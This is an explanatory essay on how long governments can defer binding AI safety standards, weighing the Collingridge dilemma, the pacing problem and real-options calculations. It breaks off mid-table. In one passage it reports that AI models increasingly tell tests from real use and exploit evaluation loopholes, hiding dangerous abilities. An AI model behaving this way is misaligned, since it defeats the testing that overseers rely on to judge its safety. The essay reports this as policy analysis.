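# How long binding AI safety standards can be deferred while safety research continues

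## What is being postponed, and why timing is hard

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, those it regards as a serious threat to health, safety or basic rights, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for such systems built into products were postponed further. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would have checked compliance.

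Governments and AI companies often reason that safety rules should be delayed until research has shown what they should require. This is sometimes sensible, because a rule written in ignorance can cost a great deal and protect nobody. But AI systems keep improving, and some of what happens in the meantime is irreversible. The question is therefore how long a government can put off binding safety standards while safety research continues. A binding standard is a safety requirement enforced by a penalty or a halt, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a developer can drop.

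### Four kinds of deferral

Postponement can mean passing no law, or passing a mild one and leaving the demanding one until later. Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, long favoured the milder approach, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants mandatory tests. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company had mostly pushed for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose what they do about risk, because Amodei thought the risks were too unclear for precise regulation.

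A legislature can also pass the demanding law and delay the date on which it applies. Companies then know what the law will require, but until that date no authority can penalise them for not complying.

A law can also take effect on time with its technical content still unwritten. Statutes tend to state aims, which someone must then turn into procedures that engineers can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes technical standards as making it easier to translate legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. Delays in writing this content can force lawmakers to postpone the date the law takes effect, as happened in the European case.

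Lastly, a developer can put off safeguards that it promised voluntarily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, a document describing how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary. A company that delays a voluntary measure isn't postponing a binding standard, but these promises serve in place of law while governments wait. If a government delays a law because of them and the company delays too, the government has little else to rely on.

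### What a usable standard consists of

A car's periodic inspection has the parts of a binding standard: a requirement (the brakes must stop the car), a test (a mechanic runs the wheels on rollers), a threshold (a minimum braking force) and a remedy (a car that fails stays off the road). Without the test, nobody could check whether the brakes meet the requirement, and failing would have no consequence without the remedy.

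Amodei's proposal for AI has the same structure. According to a summary by Fudan University, it is based on aviation safety. AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo tests and outside audits, and the government could block their deployment if they posed unacceptable risks. The Decoder reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The computing threshold determines only which models must be tested. To decide which models pass, someone still has to define "unacceptable risks" in terms of results that testers can measure.

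Missing research matters most when setting a threshold for intervention. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) separates two questions about such a threshold: what level of risk should trigger intervention, and what information would be enough to show that a system has reached it. Answering the second requires a test that works, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

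So the scientific argument for waiting applies mainly to the test and the threshold. Lawmakers can settle much of the rest (who must comply, who may inspect, what happens after a failure) without new discoveries about AI. People disagree about whether it is worth enacting those parts before the test and threshold are set.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, society can still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

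The early ignorance and the later difficulty have different causes. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on environmental and safety regulation, the ignorance arises because a new device's effects appear only once people use it on a large scale and have rearranged their habits and businesses around it. The later difficulty is mostly political, because by then the technology has firms and customers with an interest in keeping it as it is.

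Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. According to the article, regulators more or less caught up. People who would rather wait often take comfort in that history. In the article, however, catching up counts as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

Not every dangerous technology follows the pattern. The same article counts civil aviation and civilian nuclear power as successes, even though both involve complicated systems whose failures are hard to predict. They could be controlled because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the facilities and engineers could build in several layers of protection. The article lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the sources of risk that have proved harder to manage, and this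 reasonably describes general-purpose AI. For now, AI shares one helpful feature with nuclear power, because few organisations can build the most capable systems, but that advantage will last only while the ability to build them stays rare.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow faster than evidence about their risks. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Rules, like the technologies Collingridge described, can become hard to change once they are established, because an agency and an industry of auditors can grow up around a bad test and then defend it.

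Acting too early and acting too late may not be equally harmful. *Lessons from complexity theory* argues that the burdens of acting early, such as an extra safeguard after a worrying test, often add up, while the harms of delay can multiply, because a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure can spread into other systems that people's safety depends on. On that view, delay can be orders of magnitude worse. As the paper stresses, the strength of this argument depends on how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to the things around them. It is much more persuasive for software that helps run a power grid than for software that drafts letters.

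Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma and seldom read on to the remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that tolerate error, manage entrenchment as it develops, and prefer "corrigible" decisions, which people can correct once they turn out to be wrong. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma in AI arises from human decisions and institutions, so regulators can plan for it with rules that adapt to new evidence.

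His remedies suggest that a postponement is easier to defend when the choice will still be available at the end of it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

### The pacing problem

Collingridge's difficulty concerns what people know, and when. Another difficulty is that law moves slowly. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A parliament consults on a rule, drafts it, amends it and votes. An agency then has to hire people, and companies get time to adapt, so the rule can be out of date on the day it first applies.

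In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs one of those companies and has a commercial interest in how fast its products seem to improve. But his comparison holds as long as AI advances much faster than political institutions act, whatever the exact rate.

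The gap reduces how long lawmakers can wait for research. The window for a standard is the period during which it would still achieve its purpose. Suppose a rule has a window of four years and takes three years to get from first draft to first inspection. Lawmakers can then wait only one year before drafting begins. If faster progress shortens the window to two years, they have already waited too long, whatever the state of the science.

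In practice, nobody knows when the window for setting binding standards will close. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that researchers understand AI development so poorly that it may be impossible to know when governments will reach a "point of no return", after which they could no longer restrain it even if they wanted to. He therefore recommends a conservative approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws on the history of internet governance, also warns that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely, though it expresses uncertainty about whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right.

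### Compute, open weights and the spread of capabilities

Barnett names three developments that could close the window: the spread of hardware, better algorithms, and the release of dangerous models.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. Compute is useful to regulators because they can get a figure before anyone tests the model, but that figure is a weak guide to what the finished model can do.

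A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one example.

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few developers who first had it to many others. AI abilities have been getting cheaper to develop. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image-recognition program to label 93% of the pictures in a standard collection correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

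They explain the fall with two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* operations, and those operations produce a model with performance *p*:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

*f*ₕ stands for how much computation a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ for how well the algorithms use it. According to figures Pilz and colleagues cite, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for that 93% score every nine months. Over four years, the chips account for a fourfold saving and the algorithms for roughly a fortyfold one. Together they give a saving of about 160-fold, close to the 200-fold drop in the example. These rates are for image recognition up to 2022 and may not hold for today's language models.

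The formula has two consequences. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect, and this tends to keep the biggest spenders ahead. Those spenders will probably be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and others will reach it later.

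A rule that binds only a handful of large companies can therefore deal with the most severe risks, "at least for a time", as Pilz and colleagues put it. During that time, developers could use their strongest models to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. In biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, the same head start might help very little.

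Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can cut the interval short. Anyone can then run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that nobody can contain these models after release and that users can modify them to get round the built-in safeguards. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a standard that applies only before release has to be in force before the weights are published.

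### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would wait until the danger is clearer, because a rule aimed at the wrong risk does little good and is hard to repeal. Others would impose binding rules before the evidence is complete, because conclusive evidence may come only when the harm occurs. A third group would set up the regulator now, with staff, legal powers and access to information, and have it set detailed rules as research progresses. A fourth group would slow AI development until safety research catches up. They call this policy pacing, and it addresses the pacing problem by slowing the technology instead of speeding up the law.

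## When waiting is worth its cost: a worked calculation

In the 1970s economists worked out how to put a value on postponing a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between preserving land and developing it, now or later. Development is permanent, and how much people will value the untouched land becomes clear only with time. An owner who waits can still act on that information when it arrives. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

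Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. Write *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the benefits in the first and second periods, 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land, and θ for the unknown that time reveals. E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. An owner who preserves the land now and makes the second decision after learning θ can expect

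*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

An owner who also preserves it now, but settles the second decision today on the basis of averages, can expect

*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

The quasi-option value is the owner's average payoff from learning before choosing, minus the average payoff from choosing without learning. Suppose that developing the land will be worth 6 and preserving it will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 5 on average, so an owner who chooses without learning develops the land and gets 6. An owner who learns first preserves the land if that is worth 10 and develops it otherwise, for an average of 8. The quasi-option value is therefore 2. It can never be negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the same choice they would have made without learning.

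Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In the version Fisher describes, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever. It cannot recover the cost of the factory, and next period the price of widgets will permanently rise or fall. If the firm waits, it loses a period's sales but can avoid building a factory that loses money. Its opportunity to build is like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call such opportunities "real options".

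Rinehart (2025) applies the idea to AI policy in *The Value of Waiting*, arguing that regulators also hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they have new information. He concludes that waiting is often the best response when technology changes faster than the law. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, also treat AI regulation as an investment with options attached, but they include the options to expand, revise or abandon a rule as well as the option to delay it. A government can expand, revise or abandon a rule only after adopting it, so a government that regulates early may also have valuable options, and anyone arguing for waiting has to take those into account.

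### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

In the land example, only one of the two choices is irreversible, but with pollution both can be. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the resulting tension. While people are still learning how harmful a pollutant is, they may want to emit less of it in case the damage lasts, but they may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case the equipment turns out to be a waste of money.

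AI standards present the same conflict. Developers that build testing facilities and hire auditors to satisfy a rule cannot recover all that money if the rule proves pointless, and this sunk cost is a reason to wait. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which is a reason to act first.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. In its example, a society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can stop permanently at a cost of $2 billion. Each accumulated ton is thought to do $20 of damage a year, and in ten years people will learn whether the figure is really $10 or $30. Adopting the policy now is worth $0.5 billion more than never adopting it, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares only those two options, favors acting at once. Waiting ten years and then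 adopting the policy only if the damage is high is better still, by $87 million.

Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. If Pindyck's pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. If the rate stays at 2% but the society can recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it, acting now is better by $98 million.

Pindyck also made the future more uncertain by changing the two possible damage figures from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40, which leaves the average at $20. With a policy that nobody could reverse, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. The whole increase came from the lower damage figure, where a society that had acted early would regret the expense. The higher figure added nothing, since the society would adopt the policy in that case anyway. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".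 With 90% of the cost recoverable, the extra uncertainty made no difference because the society could respond to good news by repealing the policy. Acting now remained better by the same $98 million.

### An example with an AI standard

We can apply the same reasoning to a binding standard for AI. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are not estimates. A government must decide whether to adopt a standard now (period 1) or wait until period 2. It wants the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

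- The AI systems in question are dangerous with a probability of 8%.
- The standard costs 10 in each period in which it applies.
- Dangerous systems that nobody regulates cause harm of 50 in period 1 and 500 in period 2.
- Between the periods, research settles whether the systems are dangerous with a probability of one half. Otherwise the government knows no more than before.
- A standard adopted now prevents the harm in both periods. A standard first adopted in period 2 works with probability *w*, the chance that the window is still open. If the window has closed, the government can tell, and does not pay for a useless rule.

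Suppose first that the government acts now and can repeal the standard if the news is good. It pays 10 in period 1. If research then settles the question, the government keeps the standard only if the systems are dangerous, which costs 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 on average. If research does not settle it, the government keeps the standard and pays 10, because dropping it would mean an expected harm of 0.08 × 500 = 40. The expected cost of acting now is therefore

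10 + ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 10 = 15.4

If the government cannot repeal the standard, it pays 10 in both periods whatever it learns, and the cost is 20.

Now suppose the government waits. In period 1 it accepts an expected harm of 0.08 × 50 = 4. If research then settles the question and the systems are dangerous, the government adopts the standard. It pays 10 if the window is open and suffers 500 if it is not, for an expected cost of 0.08 × [10*w* + 500(1 − *w*)], or 40 − 39.2*w*. If research settles nothing, the government still tries to adopt the standard. It pays 10 if the window is open and otherwise faces an expected harm of 40, which comes to 40 − 30*w*. Altogether, waiting costs

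4 + ½ × (40 − 39.2*w*) + ½ × (40 − 30*w*) = 44 − 34.6*w*

If the window is certain to stay open (*w* = 100%), waiting costs only 9.4 and is clearly the better choice. That cost rises as *w* falls. Waiting costs less than a repealable standard only if *w* is above 83%, and less than a permanent one only if *w* is above 69%.

The results change when research is more or less likely to deliver an answer:

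| Chance that research settles the question | Waiting is cheaper than a repealable standard if *w* is above | Waiting is cheaper than a permanent standard if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One half | 83% | 69% |
| Certain | 85% | 61% |

Better research strengthens the case for waiting if the alternative is a permanent standard, lowering the required *w* from 80% to 61%. But it slightly weakens the case if the standard can be repealed, and the required *w* rises from 80% to 85%.

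The reason is Pindyck's good news principle. Bad news would not change the government's decision, because it would want the standard in period 2 even without any news. Research helps only by showing that the systems are safe, which saves the 10 that the standard would have cost in period 2. Research has a one-half chance of settling the question, and the systems have a 92% chance of being safe, so the expected saving is ½ × 0.92 × 10 = 4.6. A government with a repealable standard saves the full 4.6. A government that waited saves 4.6*w*, because it has no standard to pay for if the window has closed. A government with a permanent standard saves nothing.

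The prospect of further research is therefore a reason to wait only to the extent that an early rule cannot be undone. Someone who argues for deferral because research will soon settle the matter also has to explain why the government could not adopt a standard now and repeal it later.

Waiting also has an advantage that does not depend on research. Fisher held that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that the environmental and business versions of option value are the same. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, a reply to Fisher, rejects his proof that they are equivalent. It divides Dixit and Pindyck's option value into the value of new information and a value of postponement that exists even without uncertainty. The benefit of waiting in the AI example can be divided in a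 similar way. If the window is certain to stay open, waiting costs 10.6 less than a permanent standard. Research accounts for 4.6 of that. The other 6 comes from skipping the standard in period 1, which saves 10 and adds an expected harm of 4. People who say they are waiting for evidence may be attracted by the 6, which they would save even if the research produced nothing.

The example assumes that the government knows when the window has closed, which favours waiting. Barnett would presumably object, since he doubts that governments could recognise a point of no return. Suppose instead that the government cannot tell, and so bears the cost of 10 for a standard that no longer works. Waiting then costs 49.4 − 40*w*, which is less than the cost of a repealable standard only if *w* is above 85%. This threshold does not depend on how good the research is, because good news now saves the same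 amount whether the government waits or adopts a repealable standard.

### From probabilities to months

A minister is more likely to ask how many months the government can wait than what *w* should be. To convert one into the other, suppose that the window is equally likely to close in any month that it is still open. If *T* is the length of the delay and *M* is the average time until the window closes, then

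*w* = exp(−*T*/*M*), so *T* = −*M* × ln *w*

If the window lasts 24 months on average, the chance that it is still open, *w*, is 61% after one year and 37% after two. Waiting is better than adopting a repealable standard only while *w* is above 83%, so the longest worthwhile deferral is about 4.6 months. If the alternative is a permanent standard, the limit is about 8.8 months. If the window lasts 12 months on average, these limits halve to 2.3 and 4.4 months.

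These deferrals are much shorter than the average life of the window because the government does not know when the window will close. If it knew the exact date, it could wait almost until then. But a window that lasts two years on average will in many cases close early, and the losses from waiting are then large.

*T* is the time between the day an early standard would have taken effect and the day the postponed one does. Any time the government spends drafting and passing the later standard counts against the 4.6 months.

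The formula also makes short delays look better than they are. In the example, skipping the standard in period 1 saves 10 and adds an expected harm of 4 however long the period lasts, but a real government that waits two months saves only two months of compliance costs. If period 1 lasts a year, its costs and harms build up evenly, and no research is under way, each month of waiting saves a net 0.5. With a 24-month window, each month also brings roughly a 1-in-24 chance that the window will close, which would cause a net loss of 30 (an expected harm of 40, minus the 10 that the government no longer spends on the standard). The expected loss is about 1.25 a month, so even a one-month delay does more harm than good, although the simpler formula would allow 5.4 months. The figures in months therefore illustrate how the quantities interact, and nobody should use them as deadlines.

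### How likely the danger has to be

The 8% is illustrative, and people disagree widely about such probabilities. Gibson and Tang suggest break-even analysis for AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. The analyst works out how likely the danger would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost, rather than estimating the danger's actual probability.

Write *p* for the probability of danger and keep the other numbers as they were. A repealable standard adopted now costs 15 + 5*p*, and waiting costs 550*p* − 495*pw* + 5*w*. The two are equal when

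*p* = (15 − 5*w*) / (545 − 495*w*)

If the window is certain to stay open, acting now is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 20%, because only period 1 is at stake, and in that period the government pays 10 to prevent a harm of 50. The break-even probability falls to 7.4% if *w* is 80% and to 4.2% if *w* is 50%. For a permanent standard, these two probabilities are 10.4% and 5.8%.

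People who disagree about the danger can therefore still agree about the policy. Suppose one official puts the danger at 5% and another puts it at 10%. If both think *w* is 80%, the first should wait and the second should adopt a repealable standard. If both think *w* is 50%, both should adopt it. They might make more progress by discussing how long the window will last than arguing about how dangerous the systems are.

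The answer also depends heavily on how bad the later harm would be. If the danger is again 8% but the harm in period 2 is 250 instead of 500, waiting beats a repealable standard whenever *w* is above 59%, and with a 24-month window the longest deferral rises from 4.6 months to about 12.7. If the harm is 1,000, *w* must be above 92%, and the longest deferral is about two months.

Climate economists have struggled with the same difficulty. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) points out that pollution may do little damage below some unknown threshold and catastrophic damage above it. He thinks this favours earlier and stronger action, but he offers no formula for how much earlier or stronger. He also lists very long time horizons among the difficulties of environmental policy. A benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2%, but only $14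 at 4%, so the choice of rate can determine whether early action appears worthwhile. The AI example leaves out discounting because, over a few months or years, it would matter far less than the disputed figures for danger and harm.

### Reversibility is a matter of degree

So far we have treated a standard as either repealable or permanent, and a window as either open or closed. Real cases fall in between. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post about charitable and advocacy work, MichaelA (2023) writes that reversibility depends on how much of an action's effect would remain if people later regretted it. Some effects fade by themselves, and people can undo others. He adds that waiting also preserves an option only to a degree, since delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the chance altogether.

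A standard can also be partly reversible. Suppose repealing it saves only half of its cost in period 2, perhaps because developers have signed long contracts with auditors. Acting now then costs 17.7, and waiting is cheaper only if *w* is above 76%, roughly midway between the figures for a repealable and a permanent standard. The result is the same if repeal would save the full cost but the legislature has only an even chance of going through with it. The second case may be more realistic, since rules can become entrenched.

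A late standard can also be partly effective, for example by binding new models after dangerous older ones have spread. If *w* is the share of the period 2 harm that a late standard would prevent, and the standard still costs the government the full 10, the figures match those for a government that cannot tell whether the window has closed. The late standard must prevent more than 85% of that harm for waiting to cost less than adopting a repealable standard now.

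The example so far favors early action too much because it assumes that a standard adopted today is fully effective, although critics of early rules usually object that nobody yet knows what they should require. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the early standard relies on a bad test and prevents nothing in either period. That adds 0.1 × 0.08 × 550 = 4.4 to the cost of acting now, bringing it to 19.8. Waiting is then better than even a repealable standard whenever *w* is above 70%, instead of 83%. But if the government can find the fault and fix the test before period 2, the mistake adds only 0.4, and waiting is better only when *w* is above 82%. An early standard is therefore much easier to justify if the government can correct it as well as repeal it, which illustrates Collingridge's preference for corrigible decisions.

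How much the government learns may also depend on what it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher's original case involves "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The AI example likewise assumes that research is equally likely to succeed whether or not the standard applies. But the government might learn more by acting than by waiting if the standard required developers to report test results, and less if it stopped researchers from studying the systems.

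A government can also adopt a partial standard. *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some standard conclusions about option value need modifying when people can choose how much to develop. In one version of the pollution example in Pindyck's 2001 paper, society can cut emissions by any amount, and each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting ten years is better by $68 million, but if it costs $1,000, acting at once is better by $76 million, and the best immediate cut is a little over 60% of emissions. The case for taking the first steps now is stronger when they cost less, even if the government does not yet know enough to justify the most expensive steps.

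## The case for waiting until the danger is clearer

In the worked example, waiting was better only if the window would probably still be open when the government acted. People who favour waiting usually think it will be. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, gave unusually explicit reasons for this view in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an August 2024 essay in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. He was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models.

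Ball left open the possibility of such a law later. If future models turned out to be dangerous, he wrote, legislators could draft a bill based on evidence and aimed at the most likely risks. The federal government, which he thought better suited to the job than California, would probably act on that evidence too. He expected many other promising technologies in the coming decade and disliked the precedent of regulating one because of almost entirely speculative risks. The bill's supporters mostly agreed with him that the models of the time posed no such threat, but disagreed with him about whether there would still be time to act once models did.

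### Three conditions for waiting to fail

Ball argued that waiting would be a mistake only if models leapt from harmless to catastrophic, nobody controlled them, and policymakers remained indifferent throughout, a period he put at 6 to 18 months. The bill defined catastrophic as roughly $500 million in damage.

He found the leap the easiest of these to believe. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes just good enough to help could suddenly make great harm possible. He was more doubtful about biological weapons, because making one takes equipment and many physical steps, but he accepted that a model could give a motivated group real help.

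Dangerous models could escape control by any of four routes, and Ball thought each unlikely:

- A developer could publish the weights of the most advanced model from the start. That would take billions of dollars and an owner willing to release something known to be dangerous.
- A company that keeps its weights private could control the model badly. Ball replied that such companies can watch how customers use their models, and that getting round a model's safeguards leaves a pattern of activity they can detect.
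- Developers of open-weight models could catch up and publish equally dangerous ones. He doubted that Meta or Mistral, with investors and employees to answer to, would do so knowingly.
- A malicious group could train its own model. Only a state would be likely to have the resources, and a hostile state would not care about a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

On indifference, he noted that the federal government took sweeping control of the economy and daily life within weeks during the pandemic. He wrote that it already had powers it could use against AI companies and, at the extreme, could seize their computers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. California's legislature had also advanced SB 1047 far without any compelling evidence of danger, so he expected it to do more once it had such evidence.

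### Early rules that are hard to undo

Ball's later argument was more about what an early rule might do than about whether there is time. In 2025, after five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the government's AI Action Plan, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that "regulation invites path dependency". An early choice narrows later ones, even after people learn it was wrong.

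His example was open-weight models. Ball had entered the field to defend them because he thought that spreading the ability to build AI could stop a few companies from gaining too much power. A rule against open models might therefore help cause the concentration of power he feared. But he also accepted that open models might turn out to be terrible. He was willing to take only small steps until people understood the technology and its economics better.

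He also gave a technical example. Researchers want models that keep learning new skills after release. They might achieve this by letting a model keep a very long record of its work in view, in which case he thought governing it would not be much different from today. Or the model might change its own weights as it works, which would pose quite different risks, and a test done before release would no longer describe the model a month later.

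Ball also feared that interest groups would take over a new regulator. If AI threatened the jobs of teachers, actors or therapists, their organisations would try to use whatever powers the agency had, and a body meant to prevent catastrophes could end up protecting those jobs.

He still supported some early measures. He approved of the government's preparations for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Such machines do not exist yet, but the threat is precise enough for the government to set standards for replacement encryption. He thought biosecurity and cyber defence were close to this case. He wanted problems to be well defined before the government acted, which is possible long before they cause harm.

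Ball also supported SB 53, a later California law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 asked for less than SB 1047, but Ball had also seen new evidence of the danger. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball concluded that superhuman mathematics, and perhaps superhuman coding, were within sight. He had wanted to wait for evidence and changed his mind when he saw some, as advocates of waiting recommend.

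Rob Wiblin, Ball's interviewer, objected that the technology would never stabilize, and that early rules would give legislators time to see how the rules worked and improve them. Ball answered that government in a democracy is meant to react to events, and that even 60 or 70% confidence in a vision of the future was not enough to base policy on. That threshold is too high as a general rule, because in the worked example a far lower probability of danger could justify a standard that can be repealed. Ball's argument therefore depends on how hard it would be to repeal an early standard.

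### The moving target

*A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, argued that comprehensive rules written at the time would probably suit a kind of AI that developers were about to leave behind. His main example was the EU's AI Act. Early drafts focused on AI systems in particular uses. When powerful general-purpose models appeared, lawmakers added last-minute duties for them, including a training-compute threshold and obligations before release. Developers then started to improve models by giving them more compute while they worked on an answer, and to release them in stages. According to Leicht, this made the new provisions onerous and confusing, and further adjustments had to come through a code of practice. He thought SB 1047's compute thresholds would have aged just as badly.

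Leicht doubted that legislators could see the next change coming. Advanced chips can serve almost any approach to AI, so knowing who owns them would not have revealed the shift to reasoning models. Some research breakthroughs become public only after a company has built a product from them. If legislators instead waited to see the effects on jobs, growth and safety, a sudden advance might do its damage before those effects showed up in any statistics.

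This last point makes Leicht's essay hard to use as support for indefinite delay. He concluded that nobody yet knew enough for comprehensive regulation, but warned that certainty might come too late. Because he thought governments might need to act urgently at any time, he opposed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had just struck from a bill by 99 votes to 1. He also supported rules that do not depend on how a model works, such as reporting duties and whistleblower protections, but was sceptical of laws that take effect only when a model passes a measured threshold.

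Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offered a partial answer to the problem by proposing that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball gave more reasons in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026). Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a compute threshold goes out of date within months. Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them. A law that gives inspectors access to the company would still apply if methods changed, although the inspectors would still need to know what to look for. Rapid technical change is therefore a good reason to postpone detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker reason to postpone every duty on developers.

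### Existing law as a fallback

Rinehart, who made his real-options argument in an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that AI is governed even if a government passes no AI law. He counted more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also cited powers over consumer protection and product recalls. In his view, a new statute is often the least efficient way to govern a fast-moving industry. He answered critics who say society cannot safely wait by arguing that existing tools can already be used, that the federal government, not hurried state laws, should address speculative risks, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

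Much of that law applies after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a model whose weights are already public. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball mocked the idea that liability is enough, joking that he looked forward to suing al-Qaeda over a pandemic. Detection also requires access to the developers and their test results. If Rinehart is right that detection matters most, that is an argument for adopting reporting duties early.

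### Learning about harm through use

Laboratory safety research may not reveal how AI affects a society. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models what happens if regulators learn about harm mainly by seeing people use the technology.

The model has two periods. In the first, a regulator chooses how widely people adopt AI, from none (*x*₁ = 0) to full adoption (*x*₁ = 1). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the harm comes to light before the second period with probability *x*₁, so wider use makes discovery more likely. If no harm appears, the regulator lowers its estimate to

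μ(1 − *x*₁) / [μ(1 − *x*₁) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose the regulator can reverse adoption. If it allows full use at once, it will know by the second period whether AI is harmful, and will withdraw it if so. With δ as the weight it gives to the second period, its expected payoff is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff above requires a plus.) With hypothetical values of *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9, a regulator that could learn nothing would permit AI only if the probability of harm were below 33%. If it can learn from use, the limit rises to 49%. If the probability is 40%, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.54 in the second, because it will continue only if AI has proved harmless.

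If adoption is permanent, the regulator has to be more careful. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, a regulator that could not learn would allow full adoption, while one that can learn should start at about 59% of full adoption. If the probability of harm is 35%, the regulator that could not learn would allow no adoption, but the one that can learn should still allow about 46%, because what it learns is worth the expected loss.

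Gans was answering Acemoglu and Lensman, who assumed, as the calculation in the previous section did, that evidence arrives with time whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans compares how the two kinds of learning change first-period adoption, relative to adoption under a regulator that cannot learn. Here, an optimist would adopt AI on present information and a pessimist would not.

| How the regulator learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
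|---|---|---|
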